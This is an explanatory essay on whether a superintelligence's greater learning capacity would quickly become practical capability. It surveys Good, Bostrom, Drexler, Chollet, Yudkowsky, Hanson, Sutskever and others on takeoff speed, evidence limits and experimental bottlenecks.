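# Does a superintelligence's greater capacity make it faster and more capable in practice?

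## What capacity, capability and speed mean

Superintelligence usually means an AI, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain. People have written about such machines since the 1960s, and much of that writing concerns how quickly a superintelligent system would surpass its designers in knowledge and ability. The answer depends partly on facts about computers, laboratories and institutions, and partly on what the words mean. "Intelligent", "capable" and "fast" each cover several properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

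The reasoning at issue usually runs like this:

1. The system has greater capacity than its makers.
2. Greater capacity brings greater capability.
3. Therefore the system will soon outdo its makers.

Capacity means how well a system can think and learn, and so what it could learn to do given data, practice and time. Capability means what the system can do now, with the knowledge, skills and tools it already has (some authors prefer the word "competence"). A gifted first-year medical student may have more capacity than the surgeon who teaches her, but she has less capability in surgery because she hasn't yet learned to operate.

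The conclusion includes the word "soon", but neither premise covers timing. Premise 2 would be true whether greater capacity brought greater capability in an afternoon or over thirty years. The conclusion therefore needs another premise about how long this takes, and most of the disagreement is about that premise. Some writers expect the advantage to show almost at once. Others think that even a much better learner has to learn first. Still others think the limit lies outside the system, in the time needed to run experiments and the speed at which institutions act.

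It is easy to infer capability from capacity without noticing. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considers AI systems far more intelligent than any human and able to process the sum of human knowledge in books, video and current events. He concludes that as their intelligence rises, they will act with a matching level of "information, insight, and operational skill". Information may well follow from reading everything, but it is much less clear that operational skill does, and Sarma gives no separate argument for it.

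### What the standard definitions describe

The statistician I. J. Good gave the definition that most later ones resemble. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (Designing machines is one of those activities, which is how Good arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion, an accelerating growth in AI abilities once AI systems do the work of improving AI.)

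Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time. "Smarter" leaves some room for interpretation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that depends on how well a system actually performs.

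Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, thought that definitions of this kind miss what people mean by intelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that people call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she can't yet do anything at a high level, and call an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems, whether or not he is still learning. Suppose a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories. Her colleagues would still call her intelligent because her solutions would be as brilliant as before, even though she would no longer improve with experience. In an earlier talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) called learning and competence "dissociable components of intelligence".

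In people it takes a drug or an injury to pull the two apart. In AI, developers do it routinely: they train a system, then release a version that can stay fixed from that day on. Reinforcement learning, a method that shapes a system's behaviour with numerical rewards, is a clear case, since the trained system goes on acting without receiving any reward at all. Drexler drew up a comparison with four rows, which in slightly different words comes to this:

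| | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Happen together | Can come apart |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Comes with having it | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Copying files |

These differences can slow or speed up an AI's gains in capability. Because learning is optional, a system of enormous capacity could work for a year and end it exactly as capable as it began. To improve it, its developers would have to build in continual learning (lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use) or train a new version. Copying, however, gives a system capability without any learning of its own, which is impossible for even a gifted human apprentice. Bostrom noted in the 1990s that once one AI has reached eminence in a field, later ones can load its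 program or its connection weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned) and immediately perform at the same level.

Drexler's own interest was in control. A system that performs without learning stays as its developers left it, and he thought that people who conflate learning with performing overlook this. His distinction also shows the direction in which the inference at the top of this section holds. Learning is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities, as Good required, would also be the better learner. But a superb learner isn't necessarily more capable, because it may have learned very little so far. If "superintelligence" means what Good and Bostrom said, then a superintelligence outdoes its makers by definition, and the open question is how long a system with superhuman capacity needs to become one.

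### Knowledge and reasoning

Psychologists make a similar distinction, using terms from Raymond Cattell. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, and fluid intelligence is the ability to think through a new problem. Reciting the multiplication tables uses crystallized intelligence, while proving a new theorem relies heavily on fluid intelligence.

The terms have slightly different meanings for AI. A system's crystallized intelligence is the performance it reaches with almost no thinking, such as when a neural network produces an answer in a single pass. Its fluid intelligence is how much it improves on that baseline when it uses all its available computing time and search methods. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had both. One of its networks could propose a move in a single pass, and a search through possible continuations then found better moves.

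A system can have greater capacity than another without being more capable in general. Imagine a genius that reasons well enough to score far above any human on an IQ test but has only the knowledge available in the year 600, so it has no calculus, no germ theory and no chemistry beyond craft recipes. Imagine also a second system that reasons about as well as a present-day language model, but whose training data contain everything civilization will have discovered after a few more centuries of research. The genius would easily win at a logic puzzle that states all the facts, but it would be nearly useless if asked how to treat an infection. The genius has the greater capacity, but neither system is more capable in general.

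The genius can build on its conclusions and observations only if it can store them. If its operators reset it after every session, it starts again each time with the knowledge of the year 600. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, did something similar to building on stored conclusions on a small scale. It started with only the rules of the game and reached superhuman play by learning from games against itself.

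The two kinds of intelligence overlap, and neither corresponds exactly to capacity or capability. Thinking uses concepts that someone had to acquire first, so a mathematician who knows the existing theorems well has a better chance of proving a new one. What a system can work out on the spot is also part of its current capability. Greater capacity therefore brings greater capability at once on problems that come with all the relevant facts, but a system that lacks facts it needs has to get them first.

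### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, formally defined the learning half of the distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI researchers measured skill and mistook it for intelligence. Skill is a poor guide to intelligence, in his view, because developers can increase it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or extra training data. We can fairly conclude that a person who plays excellent chess learns well in general, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't conclude this about an excellent chess program, because the intelligence involved may have been entirely the programmers'.

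Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it has since experienced, over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. The terms have exact definitions in terms of the shortest computer program that would do a given job:

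- Priors are starting knowledge, the facts and skills a system has before it gathers any new evidence of its own. Chollet measures them as the share of the shortest adequate solution that the untrained system already contains, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training. If a fast learner picks up what it needs in ten steps, the later, redundant steps don't count against it. A slow learner that needs a hundred steps of the same material has all hundred counted.
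- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found by someone who already has both the untrained system and the simplest program that handled the practice cases.

If two systems reach the same skill under equally difficult conditions, the one that used half as much information in total scores twice as high.

Chollet's formalism also distinguishes the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the "skill program" it generates, a frozen version of what it can do at one task at one moment. The algorithm that trains a network on a video game is the intelligent system, and the finished network that plays the game is the skill program. Chollet attributes intelligence to the algorithm and skill to the network, which is close to the difference between capacity and capability. As a result, a system that could already do everything in the test on its first day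 would score badly because it would have nothing left to generalize to, even though Good would have called it ultraintelligent.

Chollet offered his definition as a useful one and denied that it was the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on the subject, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The same seems roughly true of capacity, which includes efficient learning but also reasoning on the spot and a ceiling on skill. Two students can learn equally quickly and still have different ceilings. Chollet treats the ceiling separately as a system's "potential", the highest skill it can ever reach on a task.

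### What "faster" can mean

Chollet's formula does not include time. He lists time efficiency, along with efficient use of computation and energy and the avoidance of risk, as quantities that others might want to add. Under his definition, a system that needs three examples where a person needs thirty is the better learner, even if it takes a month over each one. "It learns faster" can therefore mean that it needs fewer examples or fewer days, so it helps to distinguish the following.

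**Thinking speed** is how much reasoning a system does per hour of clock time. Bostrom considered a human-level AI whose software nobody improves and which acquires no new skills. If its hardware doubles in speed, it thinks twice as fast. After several doublings it becomes what he called a "weak superintelligence", which has about the same abilities as a human brain but runs much faster. A fast computer emulation of a particular person's brain would be an example. At first it would know what that person knew and make the same mistakes.

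**Learning efficiency** is how few examples, trials or actions a system needs to acquire a skill. Better hardware doesn't automatically improve it. For example, if a person needs forty driving lessons, a faster copy of that person would need just as many.

**Clock time to a result** is what anyone outside the system experiences. It depends on both of the others and on feedback delay, the clock time between trying something and finding out whether it worked. When each trial has to wait for the outcome of the one before, the relation is simple:

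clock time = number of trials × (thinking time per trial + feedback delay)

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the last term. Say a chemist needs 50 trials to perfect a process, with a day of thought and six days of waiting for each. That makes 350 days. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast but needs just as many trials finishes in about 300 days, which is hardly an improvement. One that thinks at the chemist's pace but needs only 5 trials finishes in 35. Now let results come back in a second instead of six days. The chemist needs 50 days, the efficient learner 5, and the fast thinker about half a day. Which advantage is worth more depends on the delay. (Running trials side by side would shorten all of these figures, provided that later trials don't depend on earlier results.)

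Writers on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, use "speed" in another sense, for how quickly that passage happens. Sarma calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes, hours or days, and soft if it takes perhaps many months or years. He stresses that these figures describe how quickly the AI's own level of intelligence changes, not how quickly the world visibly changes. But "level of intelligence" could mean either capacity or capability. A system could rewrite its own learning methods overnight and gain a great deal of capacity, then need years to turn it into capability. That takeoff would be hard if measured by capacity and soft if measured by capability.

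### An illustration: how long overtaking takes

Suppose that a single number could measure capability in some field. No such number exists, so what follows is an illustration and nothing more. If an expert group is ahead and a newcomer improves faster, both at a steady pace, then

overtaking time = head start ÷ difference in learning rates

The learning rate is the gain in capability per year of clock time, so it already reflects thinking speed, learning efficiency and feedback delay. Suppose the experts start at a capability of 100 and gain 2 points a year.

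| Newcomer starts at | Newcomer gains per year | Years until it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 100 | about 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.25 |

The newcomer in the top row learns five times as fast as the experts but still takes twelve and a half years to catch up with them. Anyone who tested them after three years would find the newcomer at 30 points and the experts at 106, and might reasonably conclude that the newcomer was nothing special, even though its capacity was greater the whole time. Starting knowledge matters as much as the learning rate. Raising the yearly gain from 10 to 100 has nearly the same effect as raising the starting point from 0 to 90, so someone who expects the newcomer to overtake the experts quickly may be assuming that it learns very fast or just that it starts out well informed. If the newcomer starts behind and gains 2 points a year or fewer, it never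 catches up.

The least realistic assumption here is that the rates stay steady. A newcomer can improve quickly while it is learning what the experts already know, but near 100 it has little left to learn from them. Suppose the newcomer that gains 100 points a year slows down when it reaches 100, by which time the experts are at 102. If it can still gain 10 points a year through its own discoveries, it catches up three months later. If it can gain only 1, it falls a little further behind every year, even though it gained as much in its first year as the experts would in fifty.

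## The case that greater capacity shows itself almost at once

A newcomer overtakes an expert group quickly if it learns very fast or starts out well informed. Some writers expect an AI with superhuman capacity to do both, and therefore to outdo its makers almost at once. The best known are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

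Proponents of this view reason that a machine can think much faster than a person, that its developers can copy and edit it, which nobody can do with a brain, and that a better reasoner needs fewer observations to reach the truth. If they are right, the system would still have to learn, but it might finish before anyone outside noticed it had begun. Some who share the general outlook don't commit to that pace. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion* that vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following human-level AI, which is compatible with a wait of some years.

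### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book includes a chapter, *Forms of Superintelligence*, on three ways in which an intellect could greatly exceed ours.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a fast emulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work (strictly, a little over 900 years) in an eight-hour working day. After one day, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would have had the equivalent of 27 years to build on what the original person knew.

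The physical world would still move at its usual speed. A teacup takes about half a second to fall from someone's hand to the floor, which would feel like more than an hour to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Bostrom infers that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or with tiny manipulators that can move faster than arms and legs. Its advantage on the first day would therefore be largest in work that consists only of thinking, such as mathematics, and smallest in work that requires waiting for something to fall, grow or arrive.

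A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would live there at the same time. Nobody can raise a population that large, but a developer with enough computers could run a great many copies of the first human-level AI on the day it was finished.

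The collective form does best on problems that divide into parts that people can solve and check separately. On other problems, extra minds add little. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Phil Goetz, a participant, doubted that numbers help much even in science. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. We can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right, but if Goetz's is, a million copies of an AI may produce much less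 than a million times the science that one would.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has experience of a mind above the top of the human range, and he explains it by comparison. Chimpanzees don't reason abstractly as we do even after intensive training, and their brains aren't too slow for it. People with congenital amusia can't recognize a simple tune although most of their other abilities are normal. Particular talents seem to need particular circuitry, so there may be valuable talents for which no human has the circuitry. An AI built with one of them would have it from the first day, at least as a capacity. (Bostrom's main example of such a talent in humans is complex language, which takes a child several years to learn.)

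Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could eventually do by first building something better. These correspond roughly to capability and capacity. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could in time create the other two. Humanity has it too, if people will one day build a superintelligence, so the difference lies in how long each would take. Bostrom expects any of the three forms to create the others sooner than we could create one from where we are now. That seems plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner.

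### What a machine has that a brain lacks

The same chapter lists ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones. AI Impacts, a research group, has reprinted the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The main items are these:

| | Human brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | At most about 200 signals a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
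| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | A warehouse of computers, or more |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Probably much larger |
| Copying | A child starts with none of its parents' knowledge | A copy starts with all of the original's |
| Sharing knowledge | Years of teaching | An exchange of files |
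| Editing | Very difficult in living tissue | As easy as changing software |

Signal speed limits how large a brain or an electronic system can be. For any two parts of a brain to exchange messages within a hundredth of a second, the brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and meet the same condition.

In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Bostrom gave speed, copying and editing as reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. They added that an AI good enough at designing AIs could improve itself. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same advantages when they imagine a civilization of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and Steve Jobs, all running at 10,000 times our speed.

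Only some of this would help on the first day. Copying would if there were spare hardware, but speed is less certain. A computer may need an enormous number of cycles to do what billions of neurons do together in one step, so the first row of the table doesn't show that a digital mind would think ten million times as fast as a person. Salamon and Bostrom have a better argument for an early speed advantage, which applies if software is the main thing missing from AI. By the time someone writes that software, there may already be hardware that can run it at far more than human speed. If the main thing missing is hardware, the first human-level AI might barely keep up with a person, and its speed advantage would have to wait for better machines.

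Editing a system or making it larger mostly affects what it could become, since someone has to decide what to change or add and then check that it helped. Sharing memories requires a common format, which Bostrom thought the first brain emulations would lack. He described all these advantages as "ultimately attainable" and treated how soon they could be attained as a separate question.

### How much an observation can tell

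Speed and copying let a system think more. Yudkowsky's older argument is that better thinking also reduces how much a system has to observe, and this argument relies on a way of measuring evidence.

One bit of evidence is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a machine has broken down and there are 1,048,576 possible causes, all equally likely. A mechanic runs a test that would come out positive for half of the causes and negative for the other half. Whatever the result, 524,288 causes remain. A second test of this kind leaves 262,144, ten tests leave 1,024, and twenty leave only one. In general,

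possibilities that n yes-or-no observations can tell apart = 2ⁿ

so twenty independent observations can at most single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses.

A second mechanic who checks the causes one at a time needs about half a million tests on average, which would take some 1,400 years at one test a day. The first mechanic needs twenty days. If she is cleverer still, she can number the causes in binary, design a test for each of the twenty digits, and run all the tests side by side in one day. Both mechanics work equally fast with their hands, so the difference comes entirely from their choice of tests, which is why Yudkowsky expects so much from better reasoning. But no mechanic can be sure of finding the cause with nineteen such tests, because nineteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 524,288 possibilities.

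Some observations carry far more than one bit. The general rule is

bits of evidence = log₂ (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The researcher Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Beforehand, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would happily bet at twenty to one that his driving licence shows that name. Two words have shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence.

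A yes-or-no test can occasionally do something similar. If only one cause in a thousand would give a positive result, a positive result provides about 10 bits. But that happens only once in a thousand tries, and a negative result rules out almost nothing, so the test yields about a hundredth of a bit on average. This is why Yudkowsky says that an additional bit of data can't be *expected* to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

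### The flickering stars and the falling apple

Yudkowsky believes this limit is extremely far above anything human scientists achieve. He argued for it with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards.

One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as ones and zeros. Within hours they notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 32 digits and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid with 512 cells to a row. The stars stop after a month and a half and about four million digits. Physicists and cryptographers study the grid for ten years, and two theories survive. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. Then a second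 grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 digits fit the five-dimensional theory and rule out the automaton. The third grid shows how the objects' motion changes and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

The people in the story work out much of the physics of another universe from about three still pictures. They can do this because a whole civilization has ten years to study each picture. They can also develop mathematics without observations, as Riemann did when he invented the geometries that Einstein later used in general relativity, his theory of gravity. Yudkowsky then replaces the people with a superintelligence and the stars with a webcam. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

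The day before, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky had discussed a real case. When Einstein developed general relativity, he had almost no data that pointed to it except a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and as far as Yudkowsky knows, he used that only to check the result. He started from the principle that a person in a closed room can't tell how fast the room is moving. He supposed that she also couldn't tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He combined this with the fact that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and arrived at gravity as the curvature of spacetime. On Yudkowsky's account, Einstein "just used the data he already had, more effectively", because he had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws tend to look like, and this greatly narrowed the choice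 of the next one.

Yudkowsky compares this with an imaginary Earth where physicists repeatedly patch Newton's theory with corrections. After decades of measurements with telescopes and atomic clocks, they unify the corrections into Einstein's equations and conclude that nobody could have found the equations with less data.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and that someone with only 20 bits would still have about a hundred candidates. He concludes that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them, before anyone tested their predictions. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that Einstein may just have been lucky, since most theorists who think they are right are wrong. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky rules out pure chance because there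 are too many possible theories and Einstein succeeded several times in a row. But many able theorists may have made educated guesses on similar grounds, with Einstein among the few whose guesses worked. Yudkowsky acknowledges that those who got there first are more likely to be remembered, and he mentions famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

### Why learning first need not take long

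One objection to this view is that a system has to learn before it can do anything impressive. Proponents reply that a more capable system is also better at learning, so the delay shrinks as capacity grows. They argue that it would think faster and need fewer trials, and that it may also find ways to spend less time waiting for results.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the last point in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book. They begin by granting that experiments can be a bottleneck for a very fast mind, as in the example of the chemist who waits six days for each result. Such a mind wouldn't have to wait passively, though. It could

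- work out the answer from earlier observations and skip the test
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick but less reliable tests side by side
- combine several tests in one, then do the extra thinking needed to untangle the results
- build equipment that experiments faster, such as a single bacterium that makes all the drugs a researcher would otherwise order one by one
- build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

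People already do some of this. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt does little harm, while space probe designers, for whom a failure is much more serious, think for much longer and fit as many instruments as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Two years is a modest saving, but the pace of the work supports their case more strongly, since improved methods and equipment let the researchers map most of the genome in the final two years.

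The reply shows that greater capacity would shorten the delay, but not that the delay would be negligible. If a side effect takes six months to appear in patients, even a system that needs only one trial has to wait six months. For the advantage to be immediate, the first item on the list has to account for most of it, with the answer already present in earlier observations. Whether that holds depends on how much a real system could infer from those observations.

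### From an ideal reasoner to a real one

The ideal reasoner behind Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises the weights after each observation. It would need infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky calls it "only a formalism". Bostrom discusses a similar ideal reasoner. According to the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, nobody can build such a reasoner, but it is a useful standard for judging imperfect ones. The standard shows that it is possible to reason much better than human scientists do, but not how much better a given machine would reason. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to full efficiency.

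One reason to expect a shortfall is that a reasoner can have enough evidence to identify a theory but too little computing power to find it. Yudkowsky estimates that a theory that takes 300 bits to specify needs about 300 bits of evidence, which is less data than even a small photograph contains. But there are about 10⁹⁰ possible theories of that length, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could check them one by one. A real reasoner needs some way of finding the promising theories without going through the rest. Einstein had one because he knew the existing laws of physics, which had taken generations of experiments to discover.

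Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime. A mind 10,000 times as fast could fit five years of study into about four and a half hours, but that speed would make no real difference to a search through 10⁹⁰ theories.

Real observations also give less information than the mechanic's tests. Twenty tests are enough for her because each is perfectly reliable and provides new information. If each test is wrong one time in ten, it yields only about 0.53 bits, and she needs at least 38 tests. If each is wrong one time in four, she needs at least 106. A test adds nothing if she could have predicted its result from the earlier ones.

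A computational physicist who writes as titotal applied this kind of criticism to the falling apple in 2023. He agrees that the first few frames could reveal a lot, including that there are objects, that space has three dimensions, and that the apple accelerates. But the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 shows little that the first 20 didn't. More pixels don't help if they show nothing relevant, as with a 400-megapixel camera that has its lens cap on.

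His more serious objection is that the frames fit too many theories. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground exerted a constant force on everything. To prefer Newton's theory, the system would have to postulate an unseen mass some 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in view. It also could not see two apples attract each other. At half a metre apart, the force between them is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple some ten billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force in the laboratory. titotal's two example pictures were also computer-generated, by software that contained no theory of gravity to discover.

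titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the system would think Newton's or Einstein's theory fairly likely. Yudkowsky's wording allows a weaker claim, on which general relativity is just one of the hypotheses that the system has thought of. The weaker claim may be true, but it does little for the system's capability, since nobody can build much on a theory that they can't tell apart from countless rivals. Even in Yudkowsky's own story, ten years of thought about the first grid leave two theories standing, and people can choose between them only when the second grid arrives.

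The two authors agree more than this suggests. titotal thinks an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws of physics far faster than they did. He also says no real AI would have only a few pictures of fruit to go on.

### The step from intelligence to power

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, also on the book's website, that greater intelligence "may not always translate directly into greater power" and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They think this changes little because they see no reason for a plateau to lie close to the human level, since brains have limits that machines don't share. Human intelligence has many limitations too, yet it got people to the Moon and put them far ahead of chimpanzees.

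This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to stall at roughly our level, but a weaker one to someone who asks how soon a system would pull ahead, because humans took so long to do so. Salamon and Bostrom estimate that a few hundred thousand years ago, early humans needed about a million years to increase production enough to support another million people. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. Human brains have changed little since 5000 BC, so people had roughly the mental capacity to reach the Moon for thousands of years before they were able to do it.

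Defenders of the fast view can fairly answer that those people had none of the advantages in the table. They thought at human speed, they couldn't copy what they knew, and every child had to start from nothing. An AI could skip most of that history wherever someone had already recorded what it needed or it could work out the answer itself. Otherwise it would have to learn by trial and error, as they did, though perhaps with far fewer attempts.

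## The case that a better learner must still learn first

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects even a superb learning machine to start out knowing rather little. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that if his company succeeds, it might produce a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great and very eager student who doesn't know very much. Its makers would tell it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job.

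Sutskever was objecting to how people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks it caught on as a reaction to chess computers and similar programs, which could beat a world champion but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, seemed to offer a way to build one, because more of it made models better at nearly everything at once. In Sutskever's view, people ended up aiming at something that doesn't exist even in nature. A human being is not an AGI if the term means a mind that can already do everything. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they make up for that through continual learning.

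Patel suggested that Sutskever was replacing one definition of superintelligence, a mind that can do every job, with another, a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed. The new definition concerns capacity rather than capability, so a system can meet it on the day its developers finish it and still be no use in an operating theatre. Sutskever therefore expects deployment to include a period of trial and error, with the system joining workplaces much as a new employee does.

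He didn't say how long that period would last. His forecast of 5 to 20 years was for when someone would build a system that learns as well as a human. Patel guessed that people who join Sutskever's company become productive on balance after about six months, which is a rough guide for a learner as good as a human. A much better learner might need less time. Patel also gave a reason to expect some trial and error however clever the learner is. Aircraft became safer and the Linux operating system became less buggy mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them, and he couldn't think of an engineering field where thought alone had produced most of the improvement.

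### Many pieces of knowledge or a few deep insights

The economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier that ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008 on the blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. Hanson summarized his side in *Debating Yudkowsky* on Overcoming Bias.

The scenario he was opposing also includes a learning stage, but a very short one. A research team discovers a powerful insight into how minds think about any subject and builds an AI around it. The AI finds the next such insight sooner than all the other teams put together, rebuilds itself, and repeats this until it is extremely good at thinking. It then learns the vast number of specific facts and skills useful in the world. In Hanson's description, it starts out "knowing almost nothing" and within a few weeks knows more than everyone else combined.

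Hanson doubted that many insights of that power remain to be found. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that broad improvements are rare and usually depend on many small ones. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so a single idea that greatly improved all of them would be very unusual. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which he said succeeded by combining many small contributions. He later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

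Yudkowsky cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for deep architectural insights, since the two species have similar brains but humans dominate chimpanzees. Hanson attributed the gap to culture. He argued that language let people precisely pass on what they had learned, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more uses for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, so a modest difference between two species could eventually have enormous effects. Hanson added that whatever first appeared in humans didn't immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their capacity to do so grow faster.

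An online essay, *Limits to Learning*, takes this further and claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little, if at all, in individual intelligence. It argues that humans have a strong urge to imitate, and that nearly everything clever a person does is copied. Its best evidence comes from people who had nobody to copy. Some Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived, because the explorers didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing. The Romans went generations without inventing anything like the Hindu-Arabic numerals that children now learn at school.

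These cases show that intelligent people can be helpless without the right knowledge, but not that chimpanzees are our equals. A creature that can learn a language and a number system by imitation has a greater capacity to learn than one that can't. One reader of the essay made a similar point, replying that some people are far better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses.

Hanson also took a lesson from the programmer Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko in the 1980s. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. Lenat concluded from it that researchers overrated architecture and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Writing on Overcoming Bias in 2008, Hanson found this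 reasonable and expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate, points out that language models didn't need it; they learned from ordinary writing. Still, they learned from a huge body of accumulated knowledge, which fits Hanson's general view better than it fits the idea of a system that begins with almost nothing and reasons its way up.

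Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one discovery would account for most of a machine's gain in ability, but they don't establish a minimum time for that gain. Lenat thought that the more one knows, the faster one can learn, so a system that starts slowly should speed up. And if ability consists of a million small pieces, a machine might collect them very quickly. A reader of Hanson's post argued that the first machine to surpass the best human AI researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many insights a week, and that its lead would then grow quickly even if every insight were small.

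### Intelligence and techne

Over history, people have become far more capable without becoming much more intelligent. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, describe this by distinguishing intelligence from techne, a Greek word for craft or skill. Intelligence is an individual's cognitive capacity, while techne is a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technological artefacts. A navigator has more techne with a satellite receiver than with a sextant, but she is no more intelligent.

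Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake us in techne, the transition will probably be prolonged, because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. The more widely abilities are spread, the longer a steadily improving machine takes to get from passing the least able person to passing the most able. It would pass someone with a hand tool long before it passed a specialist with a laboratory. People could notice and respond during that time, and Jebari and Lundborg conclude that human organizations could control AI.

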